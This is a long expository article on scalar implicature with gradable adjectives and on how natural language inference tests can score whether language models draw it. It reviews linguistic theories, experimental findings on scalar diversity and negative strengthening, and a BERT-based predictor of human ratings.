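# Scalar implicature with gradable adjectives as a test of language models

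## What a scalar implicature is and how an inference test can score it

A scalar implicature is an inference that a stronger statement is false, which a listener draws because the speaker could have made that statement but used a weaker one. Someone who hears that "the shows were good" often concludes that they were not great. "Some of the guests left" suggests that not all of them did, and "the coffee is warm" suggests that it is not hot. Linguists call a set of words ordered by strength a scale. "Good" and "warm" are the weak terms on their scales, and "great" and "hot" are the strong terms. The inference belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their sentences.

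The inference gives researchers a compact test of whether a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce words) handles more than literal meaning. Adjectives complicate this test because people draw the inference readily for some pairs of adjectives and seldom for others, so a model that always or never draws it will not match them.

### From "warm" to "not hot"

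The philosopher Paul Grice gave the general shape of the reasoning in lectures of 1967, which appeared in print in 1975. On Grice's account conversation is a cooperative business. Listeners expect speakers to say only what they believe, and to say as much as the purpose of the talk requires. Applied to "The coffee is warm", the reasoning runs like this:

1. Literally, the sentence means that the coffee is at least warm. Hot coffee would make it true as well.
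2. The speaker could have said "The coffee is hot". That sentence is no longer, and it is more informative, since it rules out more temperatures.
3. A cooperative speaker who believed that the coffee was hot would have said so. So the speaker does not believe that it is hot.
4. The speaker is informed, having just tasted the coffee, and therefore either believes that it is hot or believes that it is not.
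5. Only one possibility remains: the speaker believes that the coffee is not hot. A listener who trusts the speaker now believes it too.

If B means "the speaker believes that", step 3 yields ¬B(hot), step 4 adds B(hot) ∨ B(¬hot), and together they give B(¬hot). Step 4 is needed because ¬B(hot) alone does not entail B(¬hot). A waiter who has only seen the cup from across the room may say "it's warm" without having a view on whether it is hot, and then the listener should stop at step 3. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) therefore makes the inference depend on a speaker who is both cooperative and knowledgeable.

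Grice's reasoning needs some limit on what the speaker "could have said". "The coffee is warm but not hot" is also more informative than "The coffee is warm". If the listener inferred that this longer sentence was false, the coffee would have to be hot, since it is warm, and this would cancel out the inference that it is not hot. The linguist Laurence Horn proposed a limit in the 1970s. He suggested that languages contain ready-made scales such as some/all, or/and and warm/hot, and that listeners compare what they heard only with the other words on the scale.

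Two tests show whether a pair of words forms a scale. One is that the strong term must entail the weak one, but not the reverse. For example, hot coffee must be warm, but warm coffee may not be hot. Many people resist the first claim because they wouldn't call hot coffee "warm", but negated sentences support it. A customer who hears "the coffee isn't warm" expects something tepid and would feel misled by a scalding cup. If "warm" literally meant "warm but not hot", the sentence would be true of the scalding cup. People sometimes say "it isn't warm, it's hot", but this takes heavy stress and an immediate correction, and Horn treats it as an objection to the choice of word, not as a denial of what the word means.

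The other test is cancellation. A speaker can say "The coffee is warm, in fact hot" and take back the suggestion of "not hot" without contradiction. An entailment can't be cancelled this way: "The coffee is hot, in fact it isn't even warm" is a contradiction. So "not hot" cannot be part of the literal meaning of "warm", however often listeners infer it. Jeretič and colleagues apply the same "in fact" test to "some": Jo ate some of the cake, in fact Jo ate all of it.

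### Three explanations of the same inference

Linguists largely agree that the listener ends up comparing "warm" with "hot". They disagree about what sets the comparison off.

Stephen Levinson argued in a 2000 book that the word itself triggers the inference. In his view, listeners assume by default that what a speaker has not said is not so, and they automatically infer "not hot" from "warm" in any ordinary sentence. If the inference clashes with the context, they withdraw it. Levinson reasoned that because speaking is slow and inferring is fast, automatic inferences let people convey much with few words. The view fits "some" fairly well, but it has more trouble with pairs of adjectives for which people rarely draw the inference even when nothing in the context blocks it.

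On the contextual view, listeners infer "not hot" from "warm" only when the difference matters to the conversation, rather than by default. If the question is "Is the coffee hot?", the answer "It's warm" amounts to a no. If the question is "Has the coffee gone cold?", the same answer leaves open whether the coffee is hot, because that difference doesn't matter to the question. Relevance theorists such as Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston defend versions of this position. Jeretič and colleagues note that any aspect of the context can affect the inference, and they cite a 2015 study by Judith Degen that found it highly variable even for "some". This flexibility means the theory predicts little until someone specifies what counts as relevant.

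Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector attribute the inference to grammar, proposing that a sentence can contain a silent operator that means roughly "only". Attached to a sentence S, the operator returns S together with the negation of every alternative that S does not already entail, so "The coffee is warm" becomes "The coffee is warm and not hot". Without the operator, the sentence keeps its at-least meaning. Their best evidence comes from inferences that arise inside a larger sentence. "She has a dog or a poodle" sounds odd because every poodle is a dog, so the second half adds nothing. "The soup is warm or hot" should sound odd for the same reason, but it doesn't. They explain this by saying that "warm" means "warm but not hot" inside the first half. Grice's reasoning can't produce that inference, because it applies to whole assertions and the speaker has not asserted that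 the soup is warm. Context still has to determine which of the two structures the speaker intended.

These theories differ on which answer a language model should give. If Levinson is right, a sentence without context should still imply "not hot". On the contextualist view, a sentence without context doesn't settle whether "not hot" follows. On the grammatical view, the sentence is ambiguous, and each answer is correct for one of its structures.

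### Why hot coffee is literally warm

"Warm", "tall" and "good" are gradable adjectives: they hold to a degree, and things can have more or less of the property. The standard analysis gives each of them a threshold. In a given context c,

A is true of x if and only if deg(x) ≥ θ_A(c)

where deg(x) is the position of x on the dimension that the adjective measures and θ_A(c) is the lowest degree that counts as A in that context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coffee counts as warm from 45 °C and as hot from 65 °C. A cup at 70 °C passes both thresholds, so it is hot and it is also warm. A cup at 50 °C is warm only. Any cup that reaches the higher threshold has already passed the lower one, and this is all it takes for "hot" to entail "warm". The pragmatic reading adds a ceiling: 45 ≤ deg(x) < 65. "Good" and "great" work the same way on a dimension of quality, for which there is no thermometer.

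The threshold changes with the comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing against. At 18 °C, beer is warm and coffee is cold. Égré and Spector (2024) note in *Explaining vague language* that "large" could not always mean "larger than 50", because what counts as large depends on the comparison class and on what the speaker and listener expect. The entailment from strong to weak therefore holds only if both words keep the same comparison class. A day in January can be hot for January without being warm for July. Anyone who builds test items from pairs of sentences has to use the same class in both, or the expected label no longer follows.

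The threshold remains vague even when the comparison class is fixed. Égré and Spector give the case of someone who knows Gloria's exact height and still cannot decide whether she counts as tall. They attribute this to the meaning of "tall", whose truth conditions contain an open parameter, unlike those of "taller than 180 cm". Borderline cases complicate scalar implicature for gradable adjectives in a way that they mostly do not for "some" and "all". A speaker whose thermometer shows that the coffee is 64 °C may say "warm" because it is unclear whether "hot" applies. Step 4 of the derivation then fails even though the speaker knows the temperature, because the speaker believes neither that the coffee is hot nor that it is not. Probabilistic models of the listener handle this by treating the threshold as another unknown to estimate.

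"Tall" and "warm" are relative adjectives, whose thresholds depend on a comparison class. Absolute adjectives such as "clean" take their threshold from an end of the scale. A plate is clean when it has no dirt on it and dirty when it has any. People say "completely clean" but not "completely tall", because cleanliness has a maximum and height does not. If one plate is dirtier than another, the first must be dirty, but Ann can be taller than Bo without being tall. If "clean" names the end of its scale, no stronger word can name a higher degree, so "spotless" can be stronger than "clean" only where people use "clean" loosely, as they do for kitchen floors. This problem does not arise for warm/hot and good/great, because their scales extend well above the weaker term's threshold.

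### How the labels separate the two readings

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Older work calls it recognizing textual entailment, and researchers often use the two names interchangeably (Poliak, 2020, *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*). The task usually has three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. In one of Poliak's examples, the premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis that a woman is on the phone is an entailment, the hypothesis that she is walking her dog is neutral, and the hypothesis that she is sleeping is a contradiction.

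The premise "These shows were good" and the hypothesis "These shows were great" can distinguish a literal reader from a pragmatic one, because each reading gives the pair a different label. Read literally, the premise means that the shows' quality was at or above the threshold for "good". That range extends past the threshold for "great", so the hypothesis may be true or false, and the label is neutral. Read pragmatically, the premise also means that their quality fell below the threshold for "great", so the hypothesis is false and the label is contradiction.

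Jeretič and colleagues set out both sets of labels for "some" and "all", and the same logic carries over to the shows:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| These shows were good | These shows were great | neutral | contradiction |
| These shows were good | These shows were not great | neutral | entailment |
| These shows were great | These shows were good | entailment | contradiction |
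| These shows were great | These shows were not great | contradiction | contradiction |

The last pair is a control. Both readings give it the same label, so a model that gets it wrong has a problem with negation or with the word "great", and its other answers are weak evidence about pragmatics. In the pair that runs from "great" to "good", a pragmatic reader should reject the hypothesis even though it logically follows from the premise. That reader takes "good" in the hypothesis to mean "good but not great", which cannot be true of great shows.

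A model that answers "neutral" for good/great may be reading literally, or it may not have learned how the two words relate. Reversing the pair separates these cases, since a model that reads literally must answer "entailment" from "great" to "good", while a model that hasn't learned the scale has no basis for that answer. "Contradiction" is also ambiguous, since a model could give that label simply because the two sentences differ in one adjective, as a sentence with "good" and one with "bad" would.

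### Whether the inference belongs in the task

The table has two columns of labels, but a dataset normally has only one. Researchers have disagreed since the task began about which column is right.

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini launched the task as a competition, and they defined it in deliberately informal terms in their paper in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). (PASCAL was a European network of research groups.) A text entails a hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis's meaning from the text's, "as would typically be interpreted by people", given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. They told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one example, a text reports that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the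 cardinal died in 1993. The organizers marked the pair as true, even though the cardinal could in theory have been badly wounded and died the next year.

That first competition used only the labels "true" and "false", which would have hidden the implicature in the good/great pair. "These shows were great" does not follow from "These shows were good" on either reading, so the answer is "false" both times. Only the hypothesis "These shows were not great" would have distinguished the readings. The good/great pair can distinguish them when neutral and contradiction have separate labels.

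In 2006 Dagan and colleagues reworded the definition so that a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Under this definition, a scalar implicature counts as an entailment whenever readers usually draw it. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, consider this a merit. From "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", people infer that some passengers died, even though the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Definitions that rest on strict logical consequence exclude this inference. Korman and colleagues also cite guidelines from the fifth competition, under which "30 people were killed" does not entail "27 people died", although logically it does, since thirty deaths include twenty-seven. Presumably the organizers took the hypothesis to mean that only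 27 died, which is the same enrichment that makes "great" clash with "good".

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the original definition was too loose. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, they wanted to limit how much world knowledge could enter and to have annotators distinguish entailments from implicatures. In the example of the shows, the inference from "great" to "good" always holds, but a speaker can take back the inference from "good" to "not great." A dataset that gives both inferences the same label doesn't record this difference.

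Christopher Manning answered in 2006 that the task should feel natural to annotators without training in linguistics, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. Manning's abstract for a talk that April, in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*, describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would". One of its examples is a report that Romano Prodi and George Bush met to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A system should conclude that the US has farming subsidies, although the report only presupposes this. MacCartney (2009), a doctoral student of Manning's, took the same position in *Natural Language Inference*. MacCartney accepts the inference from several polled airlines "saw costs grow" to some companies in the poll "reported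 cost increases" because an ordinary person would accept it, while granting that all the airlines might have kept quiet about their costs.

Despite their argument, both camps preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" for what the task measures, and Zaenen and colleagues wanted implicatures to be distinguished, not removed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that the field never formally settled the matter but drifted toward Manning's position. In practice, the large datasets reflect that position. Poliak describes how crowd workers for the Stanford dataset SNLI each wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory sentence for a given caption, and how majority votes fixed the labels of the development and test items. Its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), used the same procedure and covers many kinds of text. Later researchers used MNLI to train most of the models they tested for implicature.

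Manning seems right that a test should include scalar implicature, and Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch seem right that it should be labelled separately from logical entailment. People plainly infer "not great" from "good", so a system that never does so is missing something. A score that mixes this inference with logical entailment cannot show whether the system makes it. Keeping both columns of labels answers both concerns, but it does not solve the problem of the word "typically". Under the 2006 definition, the pair is neutral if a third of readers infer "not great" from "good" and a contradiction if nine in ten do, so someone has to count how many readers make the inference for each pair of adjectives.

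Korman and colleagues would ask whether a typical reader "would be justified in inferring" the hypothesis, rather than count how many readers infer it. They drop the reference to probability because someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets can be nearly sure that he lost, even though the text leaves open who won. This standard does not obviously help with adjectives. A reader is justified in concluding "not great" only if the speaker was informed and had reason to mention greatness, and a bare premise in a dataset has no speaker.

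Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much readers disagree. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 people rate every pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair they fitted two models to most of the ratings, a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks, and checked which better predicted the ratings they had held back. For most pairs the single curve did as well as the mixture. Where the two differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better, which suggests that the raters had split into camps rather than scattered around one answer. The paper opens with a pair where the split seems to come from an implicature. If raters were divided this way over good/great, a majority vote would record one camp's reading as the truth,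 and an average would land on a point of the slider that hardly anybody chose.

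## People draw the inference for some adjective pairs and not for others

Until the 2010s, hardly anyone had counted how many people draw scalar inferences from adjectives, such as "not great" from "good". In *Scalar diversity*, van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2016) surveyed 29 experiments from 2001 to 2014 and found only two that tested scales other than some/all and or/and. They then tested 43 scales, of which 32 were pairs of adjectives and the rest were verbs, quantifiers and one pair of adverbs.

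Each of 25 participants read short statements by a character called John, such as "She is intelligent", and answered questions such as "Would you conclude from this that, according to John, she is not brilliant?" A "yes" counted as drawing the scalar implicature.

The share of participants who drew the inference ranged from 4% to 100% across pairs. Everyone inferred "not free" from "cheap", and 96% inferred "not all" from "some". The figure was 75% for warm/hot, 37% for good/excellent and 8% for attractive/stunning. Seven pairs, including small/tiny and tired/exhausted, were at 4%, which is one person in a group of this size. A second experiment used fuller sentences ("This student is intelligent"), and its rates correlated with the first set at 0.91. A few pairs still changed, such as funny/hilarious, which rose from 4% to 30%, an early sign that the rate depends on the sentence as well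 as the pair.

These numbers contradicted the uniformity assumption, the idea that what holds for some/all holds for every scale. Benz, Bombi and Gotzner note in *Scalar diversity and negative strengthening* that nobody seems to have defended this assumption. It was just the most likely reason for studying one scale so much. Some/all is unrepresentative, since only two of the 43 scales had higher rates. The variation across scales, known as scalar diversity, counts against Levinson's default view. Grice's reasoning does not predict it either without further assumptions, because the five steps that lead from "warm" to "not hot" lead equally well from "small" to "not tiny".

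### What separates cheap/free from small/tiny

Van Tiel and colleagues tested two explanations. One was availability, the idea that listeners can consider the strong term as something the speaker might have said only if it comes to mind. They measured availability in four ways, including how often people named the strong term when asked for alternatives to the weak one. None of the four measures predicted how often people drew the inference.

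The other explanation was distinctness, or how easily people can tell the two terms apart. A speaker knows whether an ice cream was cheap or free, but the line between "intelligent" and "brilliant" is much less clear, so a speaker who says "intelligent" may just be avoiding a doubtful case. Both measures of distinctness predicted how often people drew the inference. The first, semantic distance, is how much stronger a statement sounds with the strong term than with the weak one, rated from 1 to 7. The second is whether the pair has an upper bound, meaning that the strong term names the end of the scale, as "free" and "all" do.

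Linglib's *Scalar Diversity*, an entry in an online library that records linguistic findings as formal code, gives the regression results. With the other measures held fixed, each extra point of semantic distance multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.9 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.65), and an upper bound multiplied them by about 6.5 (a coefficient of 1.87 in absolute value). The average rate of "yes" answers was 62% for bounded scales and 25% for the others. But boundedness alone explained 10.8% of the variance and distance 2.7%, and all six measures together left about 78% unexplained.

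Availability may matter after all. Louise McNally argues in *Scalar Alternatives and Scalar Inference Involving Adjectives* that the measures were too crude to pick up how the alternatives people consider change with context. "Cool" competes with "cold" when it describes the weather, but with something else when it describes a jacket. Ronai and Xiang later found an effect in *Three factors in explaining scalar diversity*, using a measure based on dialogue. Participants read "The movie is good" and completed the reply "So you mean it's not ...". The more often they supplied the strong term, the higher the implicature rate for that scale (r = 0.59). For "good" they wrote "bad", "terrible" and "overrated", and nobody wrote "excellent". If listeners take the speaker to be choosing between "good" and "bad", they have no reason to infer that the movie is not excellent.

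### How "not stunning" can hide an implicature

The question that van Tiel and colleagues used is flawed because the negated adjective in it can be understood in two ways. For the pair attractive/stunning, the speaker says "John is attractive", and the participant must decide whether, according to the speaker, John is not stunning. Literally, "not stunning" applies to anyone less than stunning, including very good-looking people, but someone who says "John is not stunning" often conveys that John is rather plain. In this effect, called negative strengthening, people take the negation of a strong term to rule out the weak term too.

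Consider a participant who takes "attractive" to mean "attractive but not stunning", and who also hears "not stunning" as "rather plain". The speaker has just called John attractive, so this participant answers "no". The experimenter records that there was no implicature, although the participant drew one. Benz and colleagues lay out the four combinations, here applied to John:

| "Attractive" understood as | "Not stunning" understood as | Answer |
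|---|---|---|
| at least attractive | anything below stunning | no |
| at least attractive | less than attractive | no |
| attractive but not stunning | anything below stunning | yes |
| attractive but not stunning | less than attractive | no |

Van Tiel and colleagues had considered this possibility and rejected it. They reasoned that people were unlikely to interpret "not brilliant" as "rather stupid" when the speaker had just called the student intelligent. They also pointed out that strengthening should be strongest for words that already contain a negative, such as "impossible" and "unsolvable", but those scales had high implicature rates.

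Benz and colleagues measured strengthening directly, using the same 43 scales. They asked 40 new participants questions such as whether "He is not brilliant" suggests that he is not intelligent. On average, 42% said yes. The figure was 59% for attractive/stunning and 92% for content/happy. It was only 25% for difficult/impossible, so words with a built-in negative were not especially prone to strengthening, and the second of the earlier arguments fails. Scales with more strengthening tended to produce fewer implicatures.

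They then asked whether uniformity could be rescued. Suppose that people draw the implicature at the same rate s for every scale, and that they strengthen the negated term independently, at a rate n that differs between scales. A participant says "yes" only after drawing the implicature and not strengthening, so

observed rate = s × (1 − n)

The best-fitting value of s was 0.77. The last column below applies the formula to some of the scales:

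| Scale | Strengthening | Observed implicature | Predicted implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap/free | 28% | 100% | 55% |
| some/all | 42% | 96% | 45% |
| warm/hot | 32% | 75% | 52% |
| good/excellent | 56% | 37% | 34% |
| attractive/stunning | 59% | 8% | 32% |
| small/tiny | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| content/happy | 92% | 4% | 6% |

The predicted line did not differ significantly from the line that best fits the data. Benz and colleagues grant that this is no reason to accept the formula, and the individual scales give reasons to doubt it. It fits good/excellent and content/happy well but cheap/free badly. If it held for attractive/stunning, the true implicature rate would be 8% divided by 41%, or about 20%, which is more than double the observed figure but still far below the rate for warm/hot. The same division for some/all gives 166%, which is impossible.

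They explain the misfit by proposing that strengthening requires a middle ground. People can be neither "content" nor "unhappy", and "not happy" can describe them, but there is nothing between "some" and "none". For the 32 scales whose weak term starts somewhere in the middle, strengthening accounted for 47% of the variance in implicature rates, compared with 14% for all 43. But 29 of those 32 scales were adjective pairs, and they included all but one of the unbounded scales, so it was impossible to tell from these items which property mattered.

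### Seventy adjective pairs

In *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics*, Gotzner, Solt and Benz (2018) built items that could separate these properties better. They added 38 adjective pairs to the 32 from the earlier study, mostly to bring in absolute adjectives such as "clean" and "wet" and strong terms that are not extreme. They divided 220 native English speakers among seven tasks. Forty people answered the implicature question (whether "John is intelligent" implies that he is not brilliant), and another 40 answered the strengthening question (whether "John is not brilliant" implies that he is not intelligent). The other groups rated semantic distance, named alternatives to the weak term, or judged how kind the statements sounded.

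Across the 70 pairs, those with higher rates of strengthening in one of the two main tasks tended to have lower rates of implicature in the other (correlation −0.62). For example, large/gigantic had 74% strengthening and 22% implicature, while cheap/free had 41% strengthening and 76% implicature.

Gotzner and colleagues also classified each pair by meaning, using tests of which modifiers sound natural with the strong term. The strong term names an endpoint if it goes with "completely" or "almost", and it is extreme if it goes with "downright". People say "downright excellent" but hardly "downright good". Polarity was harder to define. For measurable properties, they called an adjective positive if it stands for more of something, so "dirty" is positive and "clean" is negative. For value judgments, they called good qualities positive and bad ones negative.

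They then fitted a linear regression to the average rates of the pairs for each task. The coefficients are changes in the proportion of "yes" answers, so 0.14 means 14 percentage points:

| Property of the pair | Effect on implicature | Effect on strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| Strong term names an endpoint (cheap/free) | +0.140 | −0.073, not significant |
| Each extra point of semantic distance | +0.132 | −0.105 |
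| Negative polarity (small/tiny) | +0.088 | +0.012, not significant |
| Strong term is extreme (large/gigantic) | −0.206 | +0.129 |
| Weak term itself names an endpoint (clean/spotless) | −0.208 | +0.146 |

The implicature model accounted for 62% of the variance between pairs and the strengthening model for 52%. Cheap/free and large/gigantic illustrate how the effects add up. Cheap/free has an endpoint, negative polarity and no extreme term, while large/gigantic has no endpoint, positive polarity and an extreme term. Together these differences predict a gap of 43 points. The observed gap was 54 points, and the other 11 reflect distance, the remaining predictors and chance.

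An upper bound on the scale makes the inference more likely when the weak term falls short of that bound. In clean/spotless, both words name the same endpoint, and only 27% of participants inferred "not spotless" from "clean". Gotzner and colleagues suggest that "cheap" may already presuppose a price above zero, in which case listeners infer "not free" without comparing the two words. If so, some of the highest rates in the study may not reflect scalar implicature in Grice's sense.

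People rule out extreme words less often, which is surprising because words further up the scale should be easier to rule out. Gotzner and colleagues think that words like "gigantic" are reserved for special occasions and don't come to mind as something the speaker might have said. When somebody does deny one ("it's not gigantic"), the odd choice of word invites a stronger reading. The polarity effect is less certain. Many of the negative pairs with the highest rates have a strong term that means total absence, such as "free", "extinct" and "inaudible", and that may matter more than being negative. Ratings of kindness predicted neither inference, although a common explanation of strengthening is that people say "not brilliant" to avoid saying "stupid".

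Strengthening suppresses some "yes" answers in this task and so hides some implicatures, but most of the diversity between adjective pairs has other sources. When Gotzner and colleagues added the strengthening rate to the implicature model, its coefficient was −0.339. Ten more points of strengthening went with 3.4 fewer points of implicature among pairs alike in the other respects, including distance and extremeness. The explained variance rose only from 62% to 66%, and endpoints, distance, polarity and extremeness all stayed significant.

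### Diversity without the negated question

Better evidence comes from tasks that don't require participants to interpret a negated strong term such as "not brilliant", which can be heard as "stupid". In experiments by Ryan Doran and colleagues (2009, 2012), for example, participants learned that Gus had eaten the entire cake and then judged whether "Gus ate most of the cake" was true. The rates at which participants drew the inference still varied considerably, both between adjectives and quantifiers and among the adjectives. Simons and Warren (2018), in *A closer look at strengthened readings of scalars*, also found evidence against uniformity using a new method.

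Sun, Tian and Breheny (2018), in *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity*, point to another design, in which participants judge whether "intelligent but not brilliant" is a good paraphrase of "intelligent". The word "intelligent" in the paraphrase rules out the strengthened reading of "not brilliant". In a study that applied this test to sentences from a corpus, the real contexts reduced the differences between scales but did not eliminate them.

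Sun and colleagues' first experiment repeated the 43-scale study with a slider from 0 to 100 in place of yes-or-no answers. Quantifiers averaged 76 and adjectives 35, much as before. They then looked for a new explanation of the variation in larger phrases such as "warm or hot", where "warm" means "warm but not hot". "The water is hot so not warm" makes sense only if "warm" has that meaning. Forty participants rated the naturalness of such sentences from 1 to 7. Average ratings ran from 1.13 for start/finish to 5.2 for few/none, and scales with more natural sentences had higher implicature ratings (r = 0.44).

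Sun and colleagues took this prediction from a probabilistic model in which a listener is unsure which meaning the speaker gives a word:

L(w | u) ∝ P(w) × Σ P(m) S(u | w, m)

Here w is a state of the world, u the utterance and m a possible meaning of the word. S is the probability that a speaker using meaning m would choose u in state w, and it is higher for more informative utterances. In an invented example, coffee is either merely warm or hot, with equal probability, and the speaker can say only "warm" or "hot". If "warm" has its literal meaning, a speaker facing hot coffee says "warm" a third of the time, because "hot" is twice as informative. A speaker facing merely warm coffee always says "warm". A listener who hears "warm" therefore gives hot coffee a probability of 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 25%. If there is instead an even chance that the speaker's "warm" already means "warm but not hot",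 a speaker facing hot coffee says "warm" only a sixth of the time, and the listener's probability for hot drops to 14%. Words that people readily narrow in this way should produce more "yes" answers.

In a combined regression, this readiness explained 15% of the variance between scales, compared with 31% for an upper bound and 11% for semantic distance. The whole model explained 63%. Sun and colleagues also tested whether people put the two words on one scale, using sentences such as "The student is brilliant but not intelligent". Participants who accept this sentence may be thinking of a different kind of brilliance, such as a pianist's. Pairs with more acceptable sentences had lower implicature rates, but this measure overlapped so much with semantic distance that it explained nothing further.

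The negated question may still be partly responsible for these differences. Ronai and Xiang tested 60 scales with the usual yes/no question and found implicature rates from 2.5% to 95%. They then had other participants read single sentences and rate how good the movie was from 0 to 100. "The movie is good" averaged 69.4, "excellent" 89.1 and "not excellent" 31.5. Someone who has just heard that a movie is good therefore has good reason to reject "not excellent", which suggests a much worse movie. The further apart the ratings for the weak term and the negated strong term were, the lower the implicature rate (r = −0.61), and this gap predicted the answers better than either of the other two factors in the study.

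### Relevance and emotional charge

On the beach, it matters whether the sand is warm or hot, because hot sand burns bare feet. Listeners may learn from such occasions which distinctions usually matter, and apply that knowledge elsewhere. Pankratz and van Tiel (2021) looked for evidence of this in ordinary writing, where people who care about the difference should often write "warm but not hot". They identified 20 constructions of this kind and counted how often each weak adjective occurred in them with a stronger one, in a web corpus of nearly 17 billion words. The opposite result was also possible, because writers have no need to add "not hot" if "warm" alone reliably conveys it.

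Implicature rates were higher for pairs used more often in these constructions. This held both for the pairs of Gotzner and colleagues and for 50 new pairs that Pankratz and van Tiel tested on nearly 2,000 people, almost all of whom answered a single question. In the new experiment, the rate was 80% for painful/deadly and 5% for emotional/sentimental. Relevance explained 4% of the variance, and all the predictors together explained 8%. The 8% is not comparable with the 62% of Gotzner and colleagues, which is for averages across people for each pair, because single yes/no answers also vary when people disagree about the same pair, and no property of a pair can predict that disagreement. Extreme strong terms raised the rate in the new experiment but had lowered it before, so the effect of extremeness remains unsettled.

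Salman and Almor (2025), in *Scalar diversity, negative strengthening, and adjectival semantics*, a commentary on the 70-pair study, propose that emotion underlies the trade-off between the two inferences. They added published ratings of arousal (how stirring a word is) and found fewer implicatures where the weak adjective was more arousing (r = −0.35). With arousal in the model, the coefficient for strengthening shrank to −0.184 and was no longer significant. They suggest that stirring words take up attention the listener needs to work out the implicature.

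The reanalysis covers only 37 pairs. Salman and Almor say the original set had 45, but Gotzner and colleagues tested 70. With about half the data, even the original coefficient of −0.339 would probably not have been significant. So the loss of significance is weak evidence that strengthening plays no part, though arousal is a plausible additional influence. Distance, extremeness and polarity still predicted implicature in every version of the model.

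### A target for each pair, and a question that leaves it alone

A program that never draws the inference would agree with 96% of van Tiel and colleagues' participants on small/tiny and with 4% of them on some/all, so its overall score would depend almost entirely on which scales the tester picked. A test of language models therefore needs a human rate for each pair and must allow for error in that rate. The rate for possible/certain was 92% in the 43-scale study and 58% in the 70-pair study, although the question was practically the same. Forty people answering yes or no give a standard error of about eight points when the true rate is near one half, so a model at 50% on that pair would be about one standard error below the 58% result and far below the 92% result.

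The hypothesis also needs careful wording. On the pragmatic reading, "These shows were good" entails "These shows were not great". But a reader who takes "not great" to mean "rather poor" will choose "contradiction", even after inferring from the premise that the shows were less than great. The hypothesis "These shows were great" avoids this problem because it has no negation for the reader to strengthen. Wording can also change the human rates. Ronai and Xiang cite a 2021 study by Sun and Breheny in which asking whether "not all" of the questions were easy gave different results from asking whether it could be that all of them were. Human rates collected with one of these questions may therefore not be a suitable target for a model that answers the other.

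## The same adjective in different sentences

How often people draw the inference depends on the sentence as well as on the pair of words. The first large body of evidence for this came from "some", where the pair stays the same across sentences. Degen (2015), in *Investigating the distribution of some (but not all) implicatures*, took 1,363 sentences containing "some" from a corpus of transcribed telephone conversations between strangers. Participants read each sentence after up to ten preceding utterances, next to a copy that replaced "some" with "some, but not all". They rated how similar the two were, from 1 (very different meaning) to 7 (same meaning). If "I sold some of them" already conveys that the speaker didn't sell all of them, adding "but not all" changes little, and the rating should be high.

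The ratings were split, with 45% above the midpoint and 47% below it. If "some" implied "not all" by default, most would have been high. "I like some country music" averaged 6.9 and "That would take some planning" 1.4. The second rating may be low partly because the paraphrase, "some, but not all, planning", is awkward English, as Degen acknowledges. But the sentence averages didn't bunch around 4, as they would have if people had answered at random.

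Several features of the sentence predicted the rating:

| Feature | Effect on the rating, in points |
|---|---|
| "Some of the" instead of plain "some" | +0.91 |
| Deleting "some" changes the meaning (per point on a separate 7-point scale) | +0.50 |
| The phrase with "some" is the subject | +0.41 |
| The conversation has already mentioned or implied the things in question | +0.31 |
| The noun has no modifier | +0.12 |

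Most of these features suggest that the speakers have a particular group in mind. "Alex ate some of the cashews" presupposes a certain supply of cashews, and a listener can wonder whether any are left. "Alex ate some cashews" need not refer to any such supply. No single feature guarantees a high rating, since 23% of the ratings for sentences with "some of" were below the midpoint. World knowledge also affects the ratings. "At some times it can be the right thing to do" averaged 6.7, presumably because few things are right at all times. The features in Degen's regression explained 14% of the variance in the ratings. The model explained 46% when it also allowed for differences between individual people and sentences, so the sentences must differ in ways that the table leaves out.

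### A network that predicts the ratings

Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019), in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, trained a neural network to predict these ratings. In their best version, the language model BERT-large turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its surroundings. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM, a type of neural network, then processes the sequence of vectors in both directions. A self-attention layer takes a weighted average of the LSTM's outputs, and a final layer converts this average into a number between 0 and 1, which represents a rating between 1 and 7.

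The network learned from 954 sentences. On the other 408, its predictions correlated with the average human ratings at 0.78. To estimate the highest correlation one could expect, the researchers resampled the human ratings. The resampled ratings correlated with the originals at about 0.93. Almost all the network's predictions fell between 2 and 6, though human ratings were sometimes lower or higher.

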